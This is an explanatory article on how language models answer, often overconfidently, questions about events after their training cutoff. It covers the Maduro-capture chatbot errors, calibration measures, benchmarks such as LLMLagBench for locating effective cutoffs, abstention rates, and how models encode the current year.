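# Overconfidence About Events After a Language Model's Training Cutoff, and How to Detect It

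## What happens when a model is asked about events it never saw

A large language model is trained to predict text, using a huge collection of writing that ends at some date, called the training cutoff. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, usually stay fixed after release. People keep using the model for months or years, so they eventually ask about events that its training text could not have mentioned. Some models decline to answer nearly all of these questions, while others answer most of them as fluently as they state well-known facts, and are mostly wrong. Researchers call a model overconfident when its average confidence on a set of questions exceeds the share it gets right. Questions about events after the cutoff are useful for studying overconfidence because an event's date shows whether the model could have learned the answer.

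On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. A little before nine that morning, Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT's reply, quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, began "That didn't happen". The reply described Maduro as still in power and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity's reply also rejected the premise, stating that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom WIRED had asked for comment, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

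WIRED called the wrong answers expected behavior, since the training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia University, disagreed. Its article in the Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January by searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributed the failure to the decision not to search. Search takes computing power and time, so the platforms do not run one for every question. An automated router determines when to search, using rules that the companies do not disclose. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have left it with fewer resources and stale data. In the Tow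 Center's view, a company that advertises live search but does not run it on a plain question about the news has shipped a defective product.

The re-test shows that the cutoff alone cannot explain the failure, but it is less clear what changed between the tests. Marcus got correct answers from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after WIRED's test and supposed that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Search did not always fix the problem either. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture*, published on 5 January 2026, describes a separate test in which ChatGPT drew on news articles and still treated the capture as speculation. In later replies, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and denied that Donald Trump was the sitting president. Trump had taken office in January 2025, seven months before the model's training data ended, if Republic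 World's date of August 2025 is right.

Neither explanation covers how a system detects that its training text is not enough to answer a question. A system has to detect this before it can search, and on 3 January that did not happen. Much of the research on cutoffs is about whether a model's words or internal values contain a usable sign that its training text is not enough.

### Three kinds of error

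The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC collected many more cases in the spring of 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to a common set of news questions. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers.

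One of the most common faults was presenting outdated answers as current. When asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died on 21 April. Copilot's reply even included the date of his death. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany after he had left office.

A second error is denying that a real event happened. After their spacecraft malfunctioned, NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. ChatGPT made the same error in its reply about Maduro.

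A model can also invent an answer that is fluent, confident and wrong, without marking it as a guess. This is usually called confabulation. When Perplexity was asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, it supplied quotations from their union and the city council that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. A model working without search can likewise invent a death toll or the winner of an election.

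The 20% figure doesn't estimate how often a cutoff causes an error, because these assistants could search the web and some of their errors came from misreading a good page or trusting an old one. Copilot, for example, reported a vaccine trial as under way based on a 2006 BBC article. The EBU's count of refusals is better evidence about confidence, as the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions. Not all language models refused so rarely, even in 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built from questions about dated news events, found that Mistral's Small 3.2 refused nearly all questions about events of that year.

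The wording of a question can affect whether a model with a stale belief gives an outdated answer or denies that an event happened. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. A model asked when he died may reply that he "is still alive as of 2025". The paper calls this a reasonable statement given the training data, and warns that an automatic grader might score it highly. But the question assumes that Foreman is dead, so the reply also contradicts the person asking, and "as of 2025" implies up-to-date knowledge that the training data cannot provide.

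The mistake in a denial is one of inference. Suppose that a training collection would almost certainly mention the capture of a president if it had happened before the cutoff. Silence is then strong evidence that no capture took place in that period. For the time after the cutoff, silence is worth nothing, because the collection would be silent either way:

$$\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid \text{event})}{P(\text{silence}\mid \text{no event})}=1.$$

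The absence of an event from a model's training data doesn't change the odds that it happened after the training cutoff. Those odds may well be low. Foreign countries seldom capture presidents, for example, so a model asked about such a capture could honestly reply that it has no record of the event and finds it surprising. But a user who asks *why* something happened has given the model some evidence that it did, and nothing in the training data could justify flatly denying it.

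An honest forecast can be as wrong as any of the three errors. "Francis was pope when my training data ended, and he probably still is" would have been false in May 2025, but it tells the reader how old the information is and that it may have changed. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) distinguishes forecasts from reports in its instructions to a model that criticizes other models' answers. An answer may describe a later event as planned, scheduled or expected if people knew that much before the cutoff, but it may not say that the event took place. A model with data up to 2025 can therefore write that three countries were due to host the 2026 World Cup. If it states who won, it is presenting a guess as fact, even if the guess is correct.

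Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025) lists six situations in which a model should abstain, and one of them, labeled "stale", covers events after training. Unlike most of the others, this situation has a correct answer, which people can find in the news. If the model names its cutoff when it abstains, the user knows to look for a more recent source.

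### Confidence and calibration

Judging whether a model is overconfident requires measuring its confidence, and there are three common ways to do that. The simplest is to have the model state how sure it is, as in "80% sure". This is called stated confidence, or verbalized confidence in much of the literature.

Another measure uses the probabilities from which a model generates text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, obtain the probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

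$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the question and the earlier tokens.

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products just because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Here the root is 0.71.

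The remaining measure is agreement. If a model is asked the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and seven of the replies name the same person, confidence in that name is 70%. Terminology varies, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "self-consistency" for a different quantity, the average *stated* confidence within the majority group of answers.

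The three measures can disagree, and researchers dispute which to prefer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues for probabilities, because they come directly from what the model has learned and do not depend on its ability to report its own uncertainty. Small models report it badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion weights, tuned to follow instructions, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reply in effect that users see only the text, not the probabilities, and act on stated confidence and on behavior such as hedging or refusing. Agreement across repeated answers can also mislead on post-cutoff questions, since a model whose training text named Francis as pope for over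 a decade might well answer "Francis" ten times out of ten.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it is separate from how often the model is right. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

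Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. With $\hat p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

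$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2.$$

For both, lower is better and zero is perfect.

A model that answers 100 post-cutoff questions with an average stated confidence of 80% and gets 15 right is overconfident by 65 percentage points. If it states exactly 80% every time, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.85 × 0.64 = 0.55. If the model had stated 50% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.25.

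Suppose next that the model abstains on 70 of the questions and still gives 80% confidence on the other 30. The result depends on which 70 it skips.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | ECE on answers given | Brier score on answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 15 | 85 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Abstains on 70 at random (averages) | 4.5 | 25.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Abstains on 70 it would have got wrong | 15 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
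| Abstains on all 15 it would have got right, and 55 others | 0 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Random abstention spares the user about 60 confident errors but changes neither score, because the scores cover only the questions the model answers. Even if the model skips the best possible set of questions, it still states 80% confidence on the rest and gets 50% of them right. Counting each abstention as a wrong answer with zero confidence lowers the ECE in the third row from 0.30 to 0.09, even though the model's behavior is the same. A calibration score for post-cutoff questions therefore means little without the number of abstentions and the rule for scoring them.

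A model could bring its ECE on the 100 questions down to zero by stating 15% confidence every time. Its confidence would match its overall accuracy but would not show which 15 answers were right. Its Brier score would be about 0.13, and only a model that gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones could do better. AUROC measures only that ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so identical confidence on every answer gives 0.5, the same as chance.

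The other trouble is that both ECE and the Brier score move with accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work through the case in which a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and gets a share $a$ right. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \mathrm{BS}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2,$$

and as long as the model is overconfident and $q$ is above one half, both scores improve as $a$ rises, though its confidence has not changed at all. Within one model that is exactly the effect of interest. If it states 80% on pre-cutoff questions and gets 78% right, its ECE there is 0.02; the jump to 0.65 after the cutoff comes entirely from accuracy falling while confidence stays put. Between models it misleads. A newer model whose training data run six months longer will get more of the same questions right and look better calibrated, even if it is every bit as sure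 of itself when it is ignorant. Yang and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. When they controlled for accuracy in this and related ways, the ranking of the two models often reversed.

Developers could publish calibration figures, but mostly do not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

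### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The discussion so far has covered only a model's outputs, but researchers can also examine its internal computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then processes the information at each position. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any position is the sum of its starting values and everything the layers have contributed so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

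Activations are the values that these internal vectors take for a particular input. Unlike the weights, they differ from question to question. If researchers record the residual stream after every layer, a model with 40 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers produces 800 vectors, or 3.2 million numbers, for a 20-token question. They usually keep only a few of these vectors, often the ones at the last token of the prompt, where attention can have drawn on the whole question and the model has not yet started its answer. If those vectors differ consistently between pre-cutoff and post-cutoff questions, a simple classifier called a linear probe could detect the difference before the model gives a wrong answer.

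## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Researchers need a cutoff date to sort questions into pre-cutoff and post-cutoff sets for training a probe, but "cutoff" can mean three different dates. The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's measured knowledge of a given kind of fact drops. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model outputs when a user asks where its knowledge ends. These dates can differ by almost three years for a single model.

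Developers don't always give a single, fixed cutoff date. For many of its models, Anthropic gives both a training data cutoff, when the data end, and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per model, such as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Published dates can also change. In July 2025, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was most reliable up to March 2025, but its later table lists January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and March 2025 as the end of the training data. Some developers publish no cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of programming knowledge, left Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models out of one analysis for that reason, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a test on financial facts,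 found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A model's own statement of its cutoff is even weaker evidence, because the model may be copying a date from its prompt. Before a conversation reaches a model, software puts it in a fixed format called a chat template, and some templates add a line about the cutoff. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found such a line in the templates of Llama, Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 models. Llama's line gives December 2023, and three Llama models gave the same date when tested in *LLMLagBench*. But copying can't explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, years before its stated cutoff. GPT-3.5's stated cutoff was September 2021, so gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date from web pages that quote early ChatGPT replies, though this is a guess.

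### Why there is seldom one sharp edge

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff and measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$,

$$\mathrm{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Bigr)=\frac{1}{\sqrt[T]{p_1p_2\cdots p_T}}.$$

The three-token answer in the previous section, whose root was 0.71, has a perplexity of 1/0.71, or 1.4.

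The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of perplexities and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicts that month's version of the pages best.

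For three families of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, the lowest point fell in March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The match was worse for newer models. RedPajama was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its lowest point was in mid-2019. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site and used web pages collected up to February 2023, but the model's lowest point was around January 2020.

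All of these models had public or well-described training data, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. They found that a web crawl from 2023 contains many old pages, including years-old versions of Wikipedia articles. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they also tried the method on closed models but could not verify the results.

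Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. The filter for C4, another public collection, was supposed to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but it let through two pages that differed only in their spacing. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The Pile's makers had deliberately repeated the 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point was gone and the effective cutoff had moved earlier, because older copies from web crawls had more influence.

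RedPajama's model may have known about 2022 despite its low point in mid-2019, because its data included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, though older copies outnumbered it. The perplexity method therefore finds the version of a page that is most common in the data, which helps to explain outdated answers, but not the last event the model could have learned about. News articles give a better estimate of that last event because they change little after publication. On *New York Times* articles sorted by month, perplexity under the older models started to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has since rerun the Wikipedia test on five more models and compared the results with an estimate from verb tense.

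Thin coverage of the months before the cutoff also makes it harder to locate where a model's knowledge ends. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains much less about its last months than it would if the developers had waited. *LibEvoBench* shows this effect with software libraries. On programming interfaces that change between releases, models' scores dropped by 4.8 points across releases that came out before their stated cutoffs, and by another 8.3 points after. Scores held steady on interfaces that had stayed the same. The paper attributes the decline to how much code using each release had accumulated by the time of training.

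A model's knowledge can also end at more than one date. Developers often train in stages, starting with a huge general collection of text (pretraining) and adding smaller, newer ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may refer only to pretraining. People's ratings of a model's answers, collected later, can add a few newer facts.

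### Writing a good dated question

The perplexity method requires the probability a model gives each token, which many commercial services do not supply. Dated questions, whose answers first became available on a known date, require only the model's answers. A model that correctly answers many questions from one month has probably seen text from that month or later.

Each test question should be dated by when its answer became public. *LLMLagBench* includes a question from January 2022 about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 UK census. The fact was a century old, but the census records had only just been released. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to economic data, so a September figure first published in October is dated to October.

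A question's answer should not have been knowable before the date of the article it comes from. *LLMLagBench* rejected a question asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which is always May 5. It also rejected one that asked who won the 2021 Grand National but came from an April 2022 article, because a correct answer could have made a model's knowledge seem to extend a year further than it did. A question must also make sense by itself. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search, forbids phrases like "according to the CNN article", since the person or model answering may never find that article.

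A question written with hindsight can reveal its answer. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" is the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. They also quote a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which no one would think to ask unless it had happened. On a set of yes-or-no questions generated from news reports, the researchers found that even weak classifiers scored over 80% by picking up such cues.

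The wording of a question affects the result even when the fact it tests is well chosen. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the map of local government. A model that knows about the reform may still use the old map when asked a plain question about an address, so plain questions would make most models that know about the change look outdated. Questions that name the reform have the opposite fault, since they bring out knowledge that a user typing in an old address would never see.

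### From questions to a date: LLMLagBench

The team behind *LLMLagBench*, at the University of Lodz, sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them into stories. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted some 8,400 questions from the stories. The researchers checked every one by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. An accepted example asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. (It was Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.)

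Each model gets the same prompt, with instructions to answer concisely and not to speculate. The prompt ends with "If you don't know the answer, simply write 'I don't know'." DeepSeek-V3 then compares the reply with the reference answer and scores it 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. In a separate pass, it marks abstentions and evasive replies.

To check the grader, two people scored 500 of the answers themselves. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

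$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 with one person and 0.83 with the other, where 1 would be perfect. These figures are probably a little flattering, because the team had adjusted the grader's settings to make them as high as possible.

The remaining step is to turn 1,713 scores into a date. *LLMLagBench* uses PELT ("pruned exact linear time"), an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) published in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It divides a series $y_1,\dots,y_n$ into segments with $m$ changepoints at positions $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_m$, choosing both the number and the positions to minimize

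$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\mathcal{C}\bigl(y_{(\tau_{i-1}+1):\tau_i}\bigr)+\beta m,$$

with $\tau_0=0$ and $\tau_{m+1}=n$. The cost $\mathcal{C}$ measures how badly a single level fits a segment. One common choice is the sum of squared differences from the segment's mean. Extra changepoints always improve the fit or leave it unchanged, so without the penalty $\beta$ the algorithm could put every score in a segment of its own.

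Grok-4's monthly average scores on the live *LLMLagBench* leaderboard make a convenient short series. From August 2024 to March 2025 they are 1.64, 1.60, 1.71, 1.25, 1.00, 0.23, 0.00 and 0.07. With squared differences as the cost, the best divisions are these:

| Changepoints | Best placement | Cost of fit | Total if β = 0.2 | Total if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
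| 1 | after December | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | after October and December | 0.07 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| 3 | after October, November and December | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.53 |

With a penalty of 0.2, the best-scoring fit has two changepoints. With a penalty of 0.5, it has only one, the drop after December. The number of edges a model's knowledge appears to have therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

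PELT does not need to try every division. It works through the series from the start, and for each position $s$ it finds the lowest total $F(s)$ for the scores so far:

$$F(s)=\min_{t<s}\bigl[F(t)+\mathcal{C}(y_{(t+1):s})+\beta\bigr],\qquad F(0)=-\beta.$$

Here $t$ is the position of the last changepoint before $s$. With squared differences as the cost, the algorithm can permanently drop a candidate $t$ once $F(t)+\mathcal{C}(y_{(t+1):s})\ge F(s)$, because a changepoint at $s$ will then always give a total at least as low. For example, if β is 0.2, the lowest total up to January 2025 is 0.44. Treating all six months as one segment gives −0.20 + 1.59 = 1.39, so the algorithm never again considers a first segment that runs beyond January.

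On the full set of Grok-4's scores, PELT put the changepoints at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. They are only six weeks apart, and a steady slide would produce the same result, since PELT can describe a slope only as a series of steps. Li and colleagues avoid this in *FinCutBench*, which has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. After testing whether accuracy declines at all, they fit a high level $h$ up to month $s$, a straight decline, and a low level $l$ from month $b$ onward:

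$$a(t)=\begin{cases}h & t\le s\\ h-(h-l)\dfrac{t-s}{b-s} & s<t<b\\ l & t\ge b.\end{cases}$$

This gives the month in which the decline starts and the month in which it ends. The researchers repeat the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions and call the end date "tight" only if the middle 90% of its estimates span six months or less.

### Three models, three dates each

*LLMLagBench* gives the following dates for three models released in 2025.

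| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected changepoints | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | October or November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

The paper gives Grok-4's self-reported cutoff as November 2023 in its text and October 2023 in its table. Either way, the model placed its cutoff about a year too early, although it knew events from the following year almost as well as earlier ones. Its developer's stated cutoff fits the measurements well.

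Claude Sonnet 4's December 2024 changepoint agrees with its stated date, which is Anthropic's reliable cutoff. After that changepoint, the average score dropped from 0.93 to 0.05. The February 2023 changepoint, where the average fell from 1.25 to 0.93, is harder to interpret. *LLMLagBench* suggests that the pretraining data ended there and that later training stages added a limited amount of newer text. But more than a dozen of the 35 models it tested, from nine developers, have a changepoint in the same month. So many companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data at the same time unless they all relied on the same web crawls.

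The questions may have become harder. Their difficulty certainly varies from month to month. On the live leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 averages 0.79 for August 2021, between 1.34 in July and 1.39 in September, and Grok-4 dips in the same month. A training cutoff could not cause a drop that lasts only one month. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 1.21 on questions from November 2024, nearly its level before the supposed first edge. Testing whether models with much later cutoffs also do poorly on the same questions would be a good check. Li and colleagues compare different models' answers in this way to look for changes in difficulty.

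The stated and detected cutoff dates for gpt-oss-120b are ten months apart. Its scores were low even before the changepoint, averaging 0.72 out of 2, and averaged 0.19 after it. The model may have learned a little from later text, since it averaged 0.24 on questions from 2024 and 0.11 on those from 2025. Both scores are so low that lucky guesses could account for much of the difference.

### What abstention after the cutoff shows

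After their last changepoint, models differed widely in how often they abstained. Google's Gemma 3 4B abstained on 13% of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from Google, abstained on 99%, as did GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 95%, Grok-4 on 77% and gpt-oss-120b on 32%.

A low refusal rate suggests overconfidence. The prompt told the models not to speculate and allowed them to decline, so a model that names a winner or a death toll anyway is presenting it as fact. Gemma 3 4B answered 87% of the questions after its changepoint and averaged 0.14 out of 2. But *LLMLagBench* did not record stated confidence or token probabilities, so its results can't be used to compute calibration error.

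Wrong answers about later events are not always caused by the cutoff. Before its changepoint, Gemma 3 4B abstained on only 0.4% of questions and averaged 0.36, so it was answering nearly everything and getting most of it wrong, whatever the date. A high abstention rate can also mislead. Mistral's Ministral 8B abstained on 92% of questions after its changepoint, but also on 80% of the whole set. The change in abstention rate at the cutoff is more informative than the rate itself. Grok-4's rate went from 6.5% to 77%, so its abstentions did track what it knew.

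*LLMLagBench* concludes that smaller models abstain less after the cutoff and are therefore more prone to invent answers. The two Gemma models fit this pattern, since the version with 4 billion weights abstains 13% of the time and the one with 27 billion abstains 46%. Llama 3.1 fits less well, because its rate rises only from 81% at 8 billion weights to 86% at 70 billion. Ministral 8B even abstains more than the larger Grok-4. How a developer trains a model to respond seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

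These rates also belong to one particular prompt. Remove the sentence that permits "I don't know" and many models would probably answer more often.

### Newer models

As of August 2026, the newest models on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard were from late 2025, and its questions stopped at October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's detected cutoff of December 2024 is a month before its stated one. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, but its scores fall from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 for the next three months and are close to zero by June. A user who relied on the August date would expect the model to know about events from that summer, but it knows hardly any of them.

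*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) examines where knowledge ends in several 2026 models. Analysts test forecasting methods on past dates, and a language model that remembers what happened next will look better at forecasting than it is. Jia therefore gave each model a month, with no other information, and asked which way the market then moved, sampling 20 answers with some randomness. Jia defined the effective cutoff as the last month for which the model claimed to recall an outcome in more than 10% of its replies.

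Jia also required a model's recalled directions for earlier months to beat chance, because a model that always makes something up would never reach such a cutoff. Three small Llama models failed, with 43% to 50% correct. The effective cutoffs of the other 12 spanned 22 months, from December 2023 for Llama 3.1 70B to October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Seven of the 12 models had stated cutoffs. The effective cutoff was earlier than the stated one for five of them, by three months for Claude Sonnet 5, six for GPT-5.5 and as many as eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matched the stated date for Llama 3.1 70B and was a month later for GPT-5.4-mini. Jia's estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is June 2024, which is seven months before the stated cutoff and the same month as the last changepoint in *LLMLagBench*. One test uses news and the other uses markets, so their agreement is good evidence that the gap is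 real.

Choosing the wrong cutoff date can change a result. Jia also showed models economic data with the date removed and asked them to name the date. Of the 17 months after January 2025, Claude Sonnet 5 got the year right for 69% of those for which it gave a usable answer. Nine of the 17 months fell before its effective cutoff, so this score may partly reflect knowledge from training rather than inference. For the eight months after October 2025, it got the year right for three.

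Some of the estimated cutoffs are sensitive to the 10% threshold. When Jia varied it between 5% and 20%, nine of the 12 cutoffs shifted by a month at most, but Kimi K2.6's shifted by as much as nine months. The estimates also depend on how willing a model is to answer. The estimated cutoff would be too late for a model that recalled earlier months well and kept inventing outcomes for later ones, and too early for a model that stopped answering while it still knew the outcomes.

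### Guesses, lenient graders and hidden knowledge

Lucky guesses make a model seem to know things after its cutoff. One *LLMLagBench* question is who won a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, and a model with no information about the match has an even chance of being right. Lenient grading, as in the George Foreman example, has the same effect. *LLMLagBench* estimated the size of the problem with a Polish model built on Mistral's Small 3.2, which got full marks on 20 of 252 post-cutoff questions (7.9%) through some mixture of luck and lenient grading. That rate is too low to hide a drop in a model that scored well before its cutoff, but it would matter for one that scored poorly.

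Abstention can hide knowledge that a model has. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of such a meeting. After they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The researchers do not treat this as proof, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date. Still, GPT-4o's changepoint in *LLMLagBench* is in October 2023, and it abstained on 99% of the questions after that. A test that counts abstentions as zero cannot show whether the model lacked later knowledge or only declined to answer.

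Multiple-choice questions get around this by making the model pick an answer. In the main test of *FinCutBench* there are four options and no way to abstain, so pure guessing gets about 25% right. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

An accuracy of 40% would then correspond to knowing 20% of the answers. Real guesses are not spread perfectly evenly across the options, so accuracy in the later months can settle somewhat above or below 25%. Forced-choice questions also don't show whether the model would have invented an answer if it could abstain, so a study of overconfidence needs open questions too.

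The safest post-cutoff questions are about events after a model's release, since Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a firm upper limit on what a model can have learned in training. The instructions a company adds to its own app can still include later news. Those for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. For pre-cutoff questions, a careful researcher would use events from well before scores start to fall and leave out the months between then and the release.

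## What year the model takes it to be

The model isn't given the date when a question's answer became public, though a researcher who writes a dated question knows it. To lower its confidence about an event, the model has to place the event after the end of its training text, which depends partly on what year it takes the present to be. A transformer has no clock, so its estimate of the year must come from the prompt or from patterns in its weights.

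The prompt often includes the current date. When the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, it answered correctly, and he concluded that OpenAI was supplying the date in a hidden prompt. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence of what the model's weights encode. To find out what the weights contribute, the Stanford paper *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured the year a model treats as current, both through its grammar and by asking it.

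### The year in the verbs

After the words "In 1960 there", a model will almost certainly continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "will". Somewhere in between, the balance tips, and the researchers call the year where this happens the associative current year. They insert each year $y$ from a fixed range into the phrase and take the first one for which the past tense is less probable than the present and future together:

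$$y^{*}=\min\{\,y : P_y(\text{was, were})<P_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}.$$

The present and future tenses are counted together because English often uses the same verb form for both. For example, "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". The five verbs together accounted for more than 90% of the probability, averaged over the years 1950 to 2050, in each of the 13 models tested.

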